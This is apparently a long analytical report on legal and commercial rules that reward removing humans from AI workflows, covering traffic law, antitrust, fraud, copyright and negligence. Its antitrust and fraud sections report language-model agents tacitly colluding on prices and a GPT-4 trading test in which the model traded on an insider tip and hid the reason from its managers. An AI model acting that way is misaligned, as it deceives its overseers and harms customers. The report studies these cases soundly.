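# Legal and Commercial Rules That Reward Removing Humans from AI Workflows

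## How a rule can reward a firm for leaving people out

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but did not ticket it. Newsday (2025) reported that they could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, so they could have ticketed a person who made the same turn.

California has since changed that rule, but it was one of many. Some laws, taxes, contracts and prices treat work more favourably when an AI system does it alone than when a person does it or directs it. Others reward a firm for keeping a person in the process. The balance matters because governments rely heavily on human oversight as a safeguard. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count by the researcher Ben Green of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used in government decisions.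 If another rule makes a human overseer expensive, a firm has a reason to do without one whenever the law allows it.

The *deployer* of an AI system is the firm or public body that uses it, and the *developer* is the one that built it. Waymo is both, but a hospital that buys diagnostic software is only a deployer, and it decides whether to pay a radiologist to check the output. The developer still affects how useful that checking is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) asks developers for interfaces that let a person follow what a system is doing, and asks deployers for training, staff rotation and practice that preserves skill.

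*Human direction* means a person's real power to set, check, change or stop what an AI system does. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its degrees with a route planner. If the software offers a single route, the driver can only take it or ignore it. If it offers the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient route and one that passes plenty of fuel stations, the driver makes the final choice. If the driver types that she wants to visit her brother, and the software asks when she is travelling and what she needs to bring, her answers shape the whole search. The software may then advise her to take the train.

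A person is *in the loop* when she takes part in an individual decision that the system helps to make, like a doctor who accepts or rejects a suggested diagnosis. She is *on the loop* when she supervises a stream of decisions and steps in only when necessary. People are *out of the loop* when the system runs without their involvement. Crootof and colleagues give the example of hiring software that scans résumés and video interviews and rejects candidates with nobody reviewing the results. (They use "in the loop" more broadly, to include some supervisors whom others would describe as on the loop.) According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest option, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Supervision from on the loop keeps the speed but depends on the supervisor's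 attention, which fades.

These labels describe a person's place in a process, not whether that person directs it. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count someone as in the loop even if she cannot effectively change the outcome, because the law often does the same. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. A lift no longer has an operator, so nobody is in the loop if its task is to move between floors, but the passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor.

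### Four ways law acts on human involvement

Crootof and colleagues sort the law's influence into four kinds: it can require human involvement, encourage it, discourage it or prohibit it.

Some laws explicitly require a human. Colorado requires government agencies that use facial recognition for decisions with legal effects to have a trained person review those decisions, with authority to change them. Other laws require a human unintentionally because of their age, such as the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, which assume that every vehicle has a driver able to control it. A legal requirement can keep a person in a role after the technology no longer needs one. In one defence case in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a practitioner reported that national law, not a technical limit, kept humans responsible for lethal decisions. The practitioner expected that law to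 change rapidly in an active conflict.

A rule can encourage a firm to keep a person involved by making that person's presence valuable to the firm. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports a health professional's decision will probably avoid review as a medical device if the professional can examine the basis for its advice. Some of these incentives lead firms to keep *token humans*, people who are there to satisfy a rule or take the blame and have little power over the result.

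In 2023, Crootof and colleagues knew of no outright ban on human involvement, though the legal scholar Orly Lobel had proposed bans where involving a person would add error and bias. Any pressure the law then put on firms to remove people was therefore indirect. The article describes four routes for that pressure.

**Silence under cost pressure.** Where a machine is faster or cheaper and no law requires a person, firms tend to remove the person. Trading algorithms act in millionths of a second, and waiting for human sign-off would defeat their purpose. In the first quarter of 2020, when YouTube was receiving more than 500 hours of video a minute, automated flagging accounted for 5,711,586 of the roughly 6.1 million videos it removed. Crootof and colleagues argue that silence is a policy choice, since the US securities regulator could in principle require a human signature on every trade.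 That is true, but silence only fails to offset the existing disadvantages of keeping a person, while the other routes add new ones.

Fiduciary duty legally requires company managers to look after shareholders' interests and brokers to look after clients' interests, which can include pursuing better returns. A manager who keeps human reviewers at a loss, out of respect for customers' dignity, could in theory breach this duty. In practice the legal risk is relatively low, because judges often defer to a fiduciary's judgment in contestable cases. The duty has more effect as a norm and as a respectable excuse, because managers can say they owed it to shareholders to remove people. Since the duty favours the same choices as the profit motive, it will mostly reinforce decisions that cost already favoured.

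**Regulatory arbitrage** means arranging an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule. The US National Security Agency reportedly minimised human review of the communications it collected, reasoning that machine processing alone would not count as a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches. Here human involvement itself triggers the legal burden, unlike in cases where the law is silent.

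**Liability rules.** Courts judge negligence against a *standard of care*, the level of caution they expect. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau have argued that once medical AI performs well enough, following it will become that standard, and a doctor who overrules it will be liable if the patient comes to harm. Doctors would still be involved, but they would defer to the AI more and more as their skills decline. In 2023, when using AI was still far from the expected standard, Crootof and colleagues thought this outcome was some way off.

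### The deployer's calculation

These pressures become comparable once they stand in the same sum as the person's wage. Let *V* be the value to the deployer of what the person catches or adds, and *w* the person's wage. Let *T* be the *autonomy advantage*: the burdens that a rule adds when a person takes part, minus the burdens it adds when none does. Burdens here include taxes, fees, expected damages and the cost of delay. With the person, the deployer gains *V*, pays *w* and carries the first set of burdens. Without the person, it carries only the second set. The person therefore stays only if

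*V* − *w* > *T*.

A reviewer who costs 40,000 dollars a year and prevents 50,000 dollars in losses saves the deployer a net 10,000 dollars. The deployer keeps her when *T* is zero but removes her when *T* exceeds 10,000 dollars, even though her work is as good as before and still worth more than her wage. When *T* is negative, the rule favours keeping a person, and the deployer may retain someone whose work is worth less than their wage.

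The number of people a rule removes depends on both the size of *T* and how many people have margins smaller than *T*, where a person's margin is the value of their work minus their pay. If *T* is 10,000 dollars, the firm still keeps a specialist whose margin is 100,000. It removes everyone whose margin is between zero and 10,000, which may be many people or hardly any. The number can also change even if the rule doesn't. If the AI system improves and makes fewer mistakes, a reviewer has less to catch, so *V* falls, and a *T* that was once too small to affect whether the firm kept the reviewer can become large enough to do so.

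*V* counts only the losses that the deployer would bear. Suppose that 15,000 of the 50,000 dollars in losses would fall on customers with no way to recover them. The deployer's *V* is then 35,000, which is less than the wage, so the deployer removes the reviewer even when *T* is zero, although she prevents more harm than she costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that when firms keep the gains from automation and pass the extreme risks to others, deployment without verification becomes privately rational. A legal rule that spares the deployer a loss whether or not a person took part lowers *V*, while one that spares it only when nobody took part raises *T*. Estimates of a liability rule's effect have to separate the two to avoid counting the same protection twice.

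The prospect of a law requiring human review can protect reviewers' jobs before the law exists, if the firm considers that it may have to hire and train reviewers again after dismissing them. *When Not to Automate* (2026) includes this risk in a scoring method for organisations. A role's "regulatory exposure" is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.4 on the consequences of its decisions, 0.4 on the rules of the jurisdiction and 0.2 on the cost of bringing human oversight back, which the method caps at 500,000 euros. A British loan-approval role with a reversal cost of 200,000 euros scores about 0.85, and the method recommends a hybrid of person and machine. In the simpler sum, suppose *T* is 12,000 dollars, enough to remove a reviewer whose margin is 10,000. If the deployer sees a one-in-ten chance that a new law will force it to spend 30,000 dollars on restoring her post, removing her has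 an expected cost of 3,000 dollars. Adding this to her margin gives 13,000 dollars, which is more than *T*, so the firm keeps her.

### Cheap automation, rule-made automation and hollow oversight

A good deal of automation is profitable without any legal help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a system that patches a software flaw in seconds, and predicts that firms will remove a human approval step because it is a bottleneck. In the deployer's sum, *V* is smaller than *w* once delay counts against the person, so the firm removes her even when *T* is zero. Repealing a tax or a liability rule would not bring her back. Critics of a particular rule can easily mistake removals like this for its effects.

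Other automation is profitable only because of a rule. The person's margin is positive but smaller than *T*, so removing the rule would reverse the decision. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a hypothetical tax-filing program whose owner nobody can trace. It provides the same service as a competitor with a known owner, but its income goes untaxed, so over time it could take the market on cost alone. The example concerns a missing owner, but a missing reviewer can be tested the same way, by asking whether the unattended version would still win if both versions bore the same burdens. The same test applies to rest-break rules that bind truck drivers but not driverless trucks, and to the US exemption that lets investment advisers who work through a website register federally.

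People can also stop directing the work while remaining on the payroll. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and occasionally pause for approval. Users approve prompt after prompt and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Long use of automation also erodes the skills a reviewer needs to notice errors. Some of the position paper's evidence on agents comes from users' own reports, but the paper also draws on decades of research in other fields. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when it fails.

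This loss doesn't show up in a headcount, since the firm employs as many reviewers as before, but it lowers *V*. Hollow oversight therefore reduces the *T* needed to remove a reviewer later. If the reviewer in the example grows tired or out of practice and prevents 45,000 dollars in losses instead of 50,000, her margin halves, and a *T* of 6,000 is now enough to remove her. Conversely, a firm can cut reviewers and keep human direction if the remaining staff set firm limits on the system and examine the decisions with the highest stakes.

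### Why nobody has to intend it

Most of these rules place a burden on something a person does, such as driving, searching or earning a wage. When only people could do these things, every firm in the trade bore the burden, so it gave none of them a reason to change its methods. Once a machine can do the work, a firm can avoid the burden by not using a person. *T* then rises from zero to a positive value, even though the wording of the rule has not changed.

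California's rule on traffic tickets is a small example. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* points out that the rule had the sensible purpose of ensuring that the ticket went to the driver who committed the violation and not to an absent owner. It worked well until there were cars with an owner and no driver. Crootof and colleagues find the same pattern across the law of human involvement. They write that the law's effects are often incidental, and that some of the rules predate any technology that would have made human involvement a question.

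Lawmakers who do consider automation can also fail to achieve their goals. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) examined five legal responses to automation, including rules on railway safety, warrantless searches and robocalls. In her account, policymakers tried to protect a stated value by simply adding a person to the loop or removing one, but left that value less protected or their goal harder to reach. She blames the habit of regulating what the machine can do while ignoring how people and machines depend on each other.

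Even a rule meant to close the gap between driverless cars and human drivers may leave them unequal. California's new regulations let police send the company a "notice of AV noncompliance" when its vehicle commits a moving violation. Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026) noted, shortly before the process began on July 1, that the law set no specific financial or criminal punishment for companies that accumulate such notices. In September, DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, still placed driverless cars and human drivers in "two different legal realities". A fine might have changed little, since Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that even a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens as a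 result of the citations. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it. If it used those powers readily after repeated notices, a driverless fleet could be treated more harshly than a taxi firm whose drivers receive the tickets themselves, making the autonomy advantage negative on this point.

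## Liability that depends on what a person knew or intended

California's ticketing rule failed because a driverless car has nobody to receive the ticket. Rules on fraud, price fixing and copyright can fail less visibly, because they require that someone knew, intended or agreed to something. When software does the work, there may be no such person, even though the company is easy to find.

Lawmakers have good reasons to make liability depend on what a person knew or intended, because that can be all that separates a crime from ordinary competition or bad luck. Two petrol stations on the same road may charge the same price because their owners agreed on it, or because both buy from the same refinery. Similarly, a false statement to an investor may be a lie or a mistake.

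To hold a company liable for a wrong that depends on knowledge or intent, a claimant has to show that the conduct happened, that it counts as the company's, and that the company had the required state of mind. The claimant normally proves the state of mind by pointing to an employee. Replacing that employee with software rarely affects the first two steps, since a shop is responsible for the prices on its website whether a clerk or a program sets them. But courts do not treat software as having knowledge or intentions, so the claimant has to find a person involved with the system who had the required state of mind. If someone told the system to do the wrong thing, she had the intention and the software was her tool. If she saw a serious risk and took it anyway, she was reckless, which is enough for some wrongs. If nobody foresaw the problem, the claimant must rely on rules such as negligence,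 which do not depend on a state of mind.

This can make *T*, the autonomy advantage, positive. Suppose what a reviewer learns would add a 2% chance of a million-dollar judgment. Her presence then has an expected cost of $20,000, twice the margin of the reviewer in the earlier example. She might also stop the misconduct before anyone sues, which raises *V*. However, a company cannot safely keep itself ignorant on purpose. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a firm counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it.

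### Price fixing without an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. Both laws allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond on its own. If every firm expects rivals to answer a price cut with their own, prices can stay high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. People find this hard to sustain without talking, and once they talk they risk committing the offence and leaving evidence of it. A firm whose pricing program reached the same prices by watching and responding to rivals would earn a cartel's profit without an illegal agreement or concerted practice.

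Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple programs could do this. Their two simulated firms sold similar products, and each let a Q-learning program choose its price. Such a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, and adjusts the score according to the profit that follows. It usually picks the price with the best score and occasionally tries another at random. Each program had fifteen prices to choose from and remembered only what both firms had charged in the previous period. With a unit cost of 1, competition in this market would settle at a price of about 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured where profits ended up between those two cases:

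profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The programs typically reached a gain of 70% to 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over several periods, so the cut was unprofitable. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, which made it doubtful that a real firm would wait for them.

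German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) had no record of which stations bought the software, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Because stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, it also used adoption decisions by brand headquarters to isolate the software's effect. Margins rose only at stations that had competitors, and in markets with two or three stations they rose only if every station adopted. The 2020 working paper put the increase at 9% on average for stations with competitors, and at 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. Margins began to rise about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs learning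 over time. But the price data did not identify each station's software supplier, so two stations using the same supplier could be mistaken for two whose programs had learned separately.

Language models made the long training period unnecessary. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

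The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other stated that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets, but they were markedly higher under the first, with profits close to a monopoly's. A merchant could choose either wording in good faith. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not.

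To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with such a sentence. The next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, or roughly 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount. Notes about price wars therefore do affect the agents' prices, but the effect is too small to explain most of the high price. In a later version of the paper, the main result also held with noisy demand, with firms that used different algorithms and with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

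Other experiments suggest that such agents coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents running simulated firms chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models could communicate and did so to collude.

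Some economists doubt that all of this is collusion. *Collusion by Mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) found that Q-learning programs often keep prices high because they stop exploring too early. Programs that explored more thoroughly competed harder, and some more sophisticated ones exploited the rest. If so, better AI could lower prices. The GPT-5.2 result counts against this as a general prediction, although it comes from a simple market with a fixed set of firms. Under either explanation, customers pay the same high price and no one has made an agreement.

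### How antitrust law has replied

Enforcers have targeted the people who choose the software and supply its data. In 2023 the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors compared an algorithm to an employee who works under a firm's direction and for whose conduct the firm is responsible. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argued similarly in *Old Crime, New Code* that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, whoever wrote the code. Both statements treat the software's pricing as the conduct of those who use it, but neither establishes an agreement with a competitor, which Glad accepted a price-fixing case requires.

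Recent cases allege that competitors agreed on prices through shared software. Typically, the claim is that competing landlords or hotels send confidential data to one supplier, whose program recommends prices to all of them. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and the question is whether the competitors also had an understanding with one another, known as the "rim". In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. But on July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived a claim against Atlantic City casino-hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

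The difference lies largely in whether the software pools confidential information supplied by competitors. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that a claim can proceed if it does and fails if it doesn't. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) lists what persuaded the Third Circuit: the hotels gave current, non-public data to a common platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. Removing the person who reviews recommendations would not help a hotel in that position. A manager's frequent overrides would be evidence that the hotel set its prices independently, whereas an automatic system would follow every recommendation. For shared software that pools confidential data, *T* is probably negative.

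Lawsuits over rental software have produced the largest payments. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage, a Texas software company, and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court has approved the settlements, according to an October 15, 2026 filing reported in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. RealPage also settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. The terms summarized by Glad include a requirement to use only rental data at least twelve months old, a ban on reporting prices for areas smaller than a state, and a court-appointed monitor. Morrison Foerster report that in the third quarter of 2026 a federal court let a group of state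 attorneys general continue their own case against RealPage and three landlords.

Criminal liability for algorithmic pricing is less certain. David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty in 2015, but he and his competitors had agreed on prices before using software to apply them. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, and that the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rental software before choosing civil ones.

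California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The act prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends. Lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that use competitors' non-public data, and they left "coerce" undefined, as Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) notes. According to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the act does not affect firms that use their own proprietary tools. Two sellers who rent the same language model and show it each other's prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would break the new rule only if they also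 conspired or one coerced the other.

AB 325 may matter more for its change to court procedure. A complaint under California's antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, as federal complaints generally must. Morgan Lewis expects more claims to reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. That reduces the value of silent software, since an innocent firm may still have to pay for a long case. Glad reminded companies that every query to a language-model pricing tool leaves a log. The engineers and salespeople who work with such a tool could also become whistleblowers.

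A firm whose own program learns from public prices, with no contact with competitors, probably falls outside both Section 1 and Article 101 today. This gap is harder to close than one caused by a lack of intent, because even a manager who knows that her program keeps prices high has not made an agreement with anyone. A human pricing manager who merely follows competitors' prices is acting just as lawfully. The program's advantage is that it may keep prices high without the phone call to a competitor that a person would be tempted to make.

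If agents negotiate with each other directly, even that protection could disappear. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. A court could conclude that they can form an illegal contract in the same way, though that would apply a commercial statute to a field it was not written for.

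### Fraud, market manipulation and the mind of a company

US securities fraud requires an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Spoofing is a more specific offence, in which a trader places an order intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it, so that other traders misread demand. Fast trading programs routinely cancel orders for legitimate reasons, and only intent distinguishes those cancellations from spoofing.

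Prosecutors have still succeeded when a person planned a scheme and software carried it out. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a commodities trader whose programs placed large orders and cancelled them within fractions of a second. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would use orders as decoys, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017. If a firm instead told a learning system only to maximise trading profit, the system might learn without further instruction that placing and cancelling large orders moves the price. The pattern of trades could be the same as Coscia's, but no programmer could testify that someone had asked for decoys.

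Language models can already behave in ways that would be misconduct in a person. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio. The model received a tip about a merger and had been told that its managers disapproved of insider trading. In most runs it traded on the tip and then concealed the reason when it reported to them. A human trader who did this would have had every mental state the offence requires, and his employer would have been liable for what he did.

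American courts usually attribute an employee's intent to the company. They have held companies criminally liable on this basis since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), provided the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit also allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. The bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the jury could find that it knew of both the withdrawals and the duty to report them even if no single employee knew both. Later courts have been reluctant to establish an intent to deceive this way. Adding together employees' knowledge also cannot show that a company knew a fact recorded only in a model's log, because no employee knows it.

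Britain starts from a narrower rule, which attributes to a company only the intent of its most senior people. Parliament extended this to senior managers for economic crimes in 2023. Since September 2025, a large organisation has also been liable if it fails to prevent a fraud by an "associated person", such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. It can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable prevention procedures. Prosecutors do not have to prove what the directors knew, but someone must still have committed the fraud. If a sales agent built on a language model misleads customers and no person intended it to, there may have been no fraud for the company to prevent.

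The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed two ways to close the gap. One, in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), is for the law to sometimes treat a company as knowing what its algorithm "knows". He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and Diamantis argues that a company can depend on an algorithm in a similar way. Under such a rule, a bank whose software had flagged a suspicious pattern could not plead ignorance on the grounds that no employee had opened the file.

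The proposal works better for knowledge than for intention. Information in a database resembles an entry in Otto's notebook, but the notebook has no intentions. The proposal could also give companies an odd reason to keep human reviewers. Otto's notebook counts as memory partly because he trusts it without checking. If courts applied that condition, a company that questioned its software's output would be less responsible for what the software contained than one that accepted everything.

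Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) avoids the philosophy of mind by extending employment law. It proposes that courts hold a company responsible for an algorithm as though it were an employee if the company has substantial control over it and draws substantial benefit from it. Claimants could then use rules that courts already know how to apply. For wrongs that require intent, a judge would still have to decide what the algorithm intended, probably from its behaviour. The proposal also depends on how courts define control. If control means active supervision, a firm could escape liability by supervising less. The power to change or stop the system is a better definition because a deployer keeps that power whether or not it uses it. That definition could still exclude a small business that rents a model and can do little except cancel its subscription.

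Courts have not generally adopted either proposal. Some legislatures have instead barred the defence that an AI acted on its own. Some scholars would judge an AI system's conduct by objective standards.

In the meantime, the protection is strongest for crimes that require specific intent and for the first occurrence, before anyone at the company understands what the system does. It weakens after a complaint, an audit or a regulator's letter, because the people in charge then know and are at least reckless if they leave the system running. The protection also varies by jurisdiction. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order likely to give misleading signals about supply or price can be manipulation whatever the trader intended, and only the criminal offence requires intent. A trading firm active in both markets would gain little from removing its supervisors, since the European regulator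 could fine it anyway.

### Websites whose staff look at posts

In copyright law, a firm is often at risk because of what its staff know. A US website that stores material for its users is protected from damages for their copyright infringements if it meets the conditions of a legal protection called a *safe harbour*. The user, not the company, must have directed the storage. If the company learns of an infringement, or of facts that make it obvious, it must promptly remove the material. It also must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The statute does not require the company to monitor what users post, and using a moderator can put each of these conditions at risk, because the moderator may select posts, notice an infringement or exercise control.

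In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), human moderation put a platform's copyright safe harbour at risk. LiveJournal hosted a celebrity-gossip forum where moderators decided which user submissions to publish. Most of the moderators were volunteers, but LiveJournal paid their leader. They published about a third of the submissions, including seven posts with twenty photographs that belonged to Mavrix, a celebrity photo agency. The trial court applied the safe harbour. The Ninth Circuit reversed because a jury might find that the moderators were LiveJournal's agents and that their choices went beyond helping users make material accessible. If so, LiveJournal, rather than its users, would have published the photographs.

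In the earlier *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the safe harbour covered YouTube's "related videos" feature, noting that it ran automatically, without staff taking part. The court was less sure about clips that YouTube employees had picked by hand to license to the phone company Verizon, and sent that question back to the trial court. YouTube won on that question too, in 2013, but would not have faced it if software had picked the clips.

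*Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025) narrows the risk. Record companies had sued the video site in 2009 over users' videos that contained their music. Vimeo's employees had watched, commented on and "liked" some of these videos, and promoted a few. The Second Circuit held that Vimeo kept its safe harbour despite this. The infringement was not obvious, because an ordinary employee who hears a famous song in a video cannot be expected to know whether the user had a licence or was making fair use of the song. The court also held that promoting some videos and discouraging others did not give Vimeo the kind of control that forfeits the safe harbour.

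The two rulings do not directly contradict each other. *Mavrix* depended on who had directed the storage, in a forum where nothing appeared until a moderator approved it, while *Vimeo* concerned what staff knew and controlled once users had uploaded the videos themselves. The Ninth Circuit has also limited its *Mavrix* decision. In *Ventura v. Motherless* (2018), it protected a pornography site whose owner looked through uploads and removed illegal material, because he was screening out the worst material, not choosing what to publish.

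A website can therefore have people remove bad posts at fairly low risk, especially in New York. Automation still offers a legal advantage mainly in the western states, for sites where staff choose what goes up. Even there, the advantage is more about avoiding litigation costs than avoiding certain liability, since *Mavrix* only sent the question to a jury. Automated selection also carries some risk, because *Viacom* approved a feature that responded to users, and a model that chose posts to suit the company's own commercial plans would be a different case. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses the general problem by providing that a host does not lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

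### When only a machine reads

Crootof and colleagues cite three academic defenders of the National Security Agency's reported reasoning that a computer could sort intercepted messages without carrying out a "search". Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued in the Washington Post in 2005 that machine processing does not in itself invade privacy, and that most of what the machine sifts will never reach an intelligence officer. Bruce Boyden argued in 2012 that the Wiretap Act, the federal law against intercepting communications, has always applied only when there is at least a prospect that a person will review them. Matthew Tokson argued in 2011 that purely automated processing does not violate the Fourth Amendment.

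Tokson's argument excuses automated processing, but it would also protect customers from government searches. American courts have often held that people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. But if exposure to a machine is no loss of privacy, a customer whose emails pass only through a provider's computers has kept her privacy in them, and the police still need a warrant to read them.

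Ryan Calo objected, also in 2011, that a person can suffer a privacy harm without being seen. He distinguishes the discomfort of unwanted observation from the unexpected or forced use of someone's information against her. If a program reads a woman's messages, infers that she is pregnant and raises her insurance premium, it makes little difference to her that no employee knows. Posner's argument addresses only the discomfort, not the higher premium. This was easier to overlook in 2005, when computers mostly sorted messages for people to read later. As systems make more decisions themselves, a human reader adds less to the harm.

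The argument that no human read or heard a communication is a weak defence for private companies. The Wiretap Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and the definition does not mention a human reader. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims that Google had illegally scanned Gmail messages to target advertising, although software did the scanning. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another judge in the same district let callers sue over an AI system that listened to their calls with companies' customer-service lines. The judge found it enough at that stage, under California's wiretapping law, that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models. Neither ruling was a final judgment, but a company relying on this argument would still have to defend itself at length.

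The argument is weak in Europe. The EU's data protection law applies to "processing", which includes automated operations, and it adds restrictions when no person is involved in a decision with serious effects. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to privacy applies from the first automated stage of bulk interception, but that the intrusion grows as the process moves towards a person examining someone's messages.

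US surveillance agencies have more freedom because secrecy makes their programmes hard to challenge in court. In ordinary criminal cases, though, police may need a warrant to open files that no human has viewed. Google's software once matched four images in a man's email to known images of child abuse, and Google reported them without any employee opening the files. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the officer saw more than anyone at Google had seen. The Second Circuit took the same view of the warrant requirement in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but other appeals courts have accepted a software match as sufficient. In circuits that follow *Wilson*, the officer could have viewed the same images without a warrant if a Google employee had viewed them first.

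## Negligence, product liability and who pays when no one was in charge

A patient whose doctor overlooks a tumour does not have to prove what the doctor knew or intended, so the gap that protects a self-taught pricing program does little for a hospital. But she still has to show that someone was careless or that a product was defective, and replacing the doctor with software changes which of these she can prove and against whom.

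American courts often explain *negligence*, or taking less care than the law expects, with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. A person is negligent if she skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Skipping a $50 check is negligent if the check would have removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 loss, because the expected loss is $100, more than the check costs. With doctors and other professionals, courts mostly ask what a competent colleague would have done.

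Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must also pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and trained them. *Product liability* falls on the maker of a defective product. It is strict, so the victim must prove a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings, but not that the maker was careless. In design cases, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which brings the test close to negligence.

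### The same missed bleed in two hospitals

Suppose a brain scan shows a bleed that a competent radiologist would notice. A radiologist employed by a hospital reads the scan with the help of software and misses the bleed. She is negligent, and the hospital pays because she is its employee. The software's maker will probably pay nothing. American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to medical software, largely because a doctor makes the final decision.

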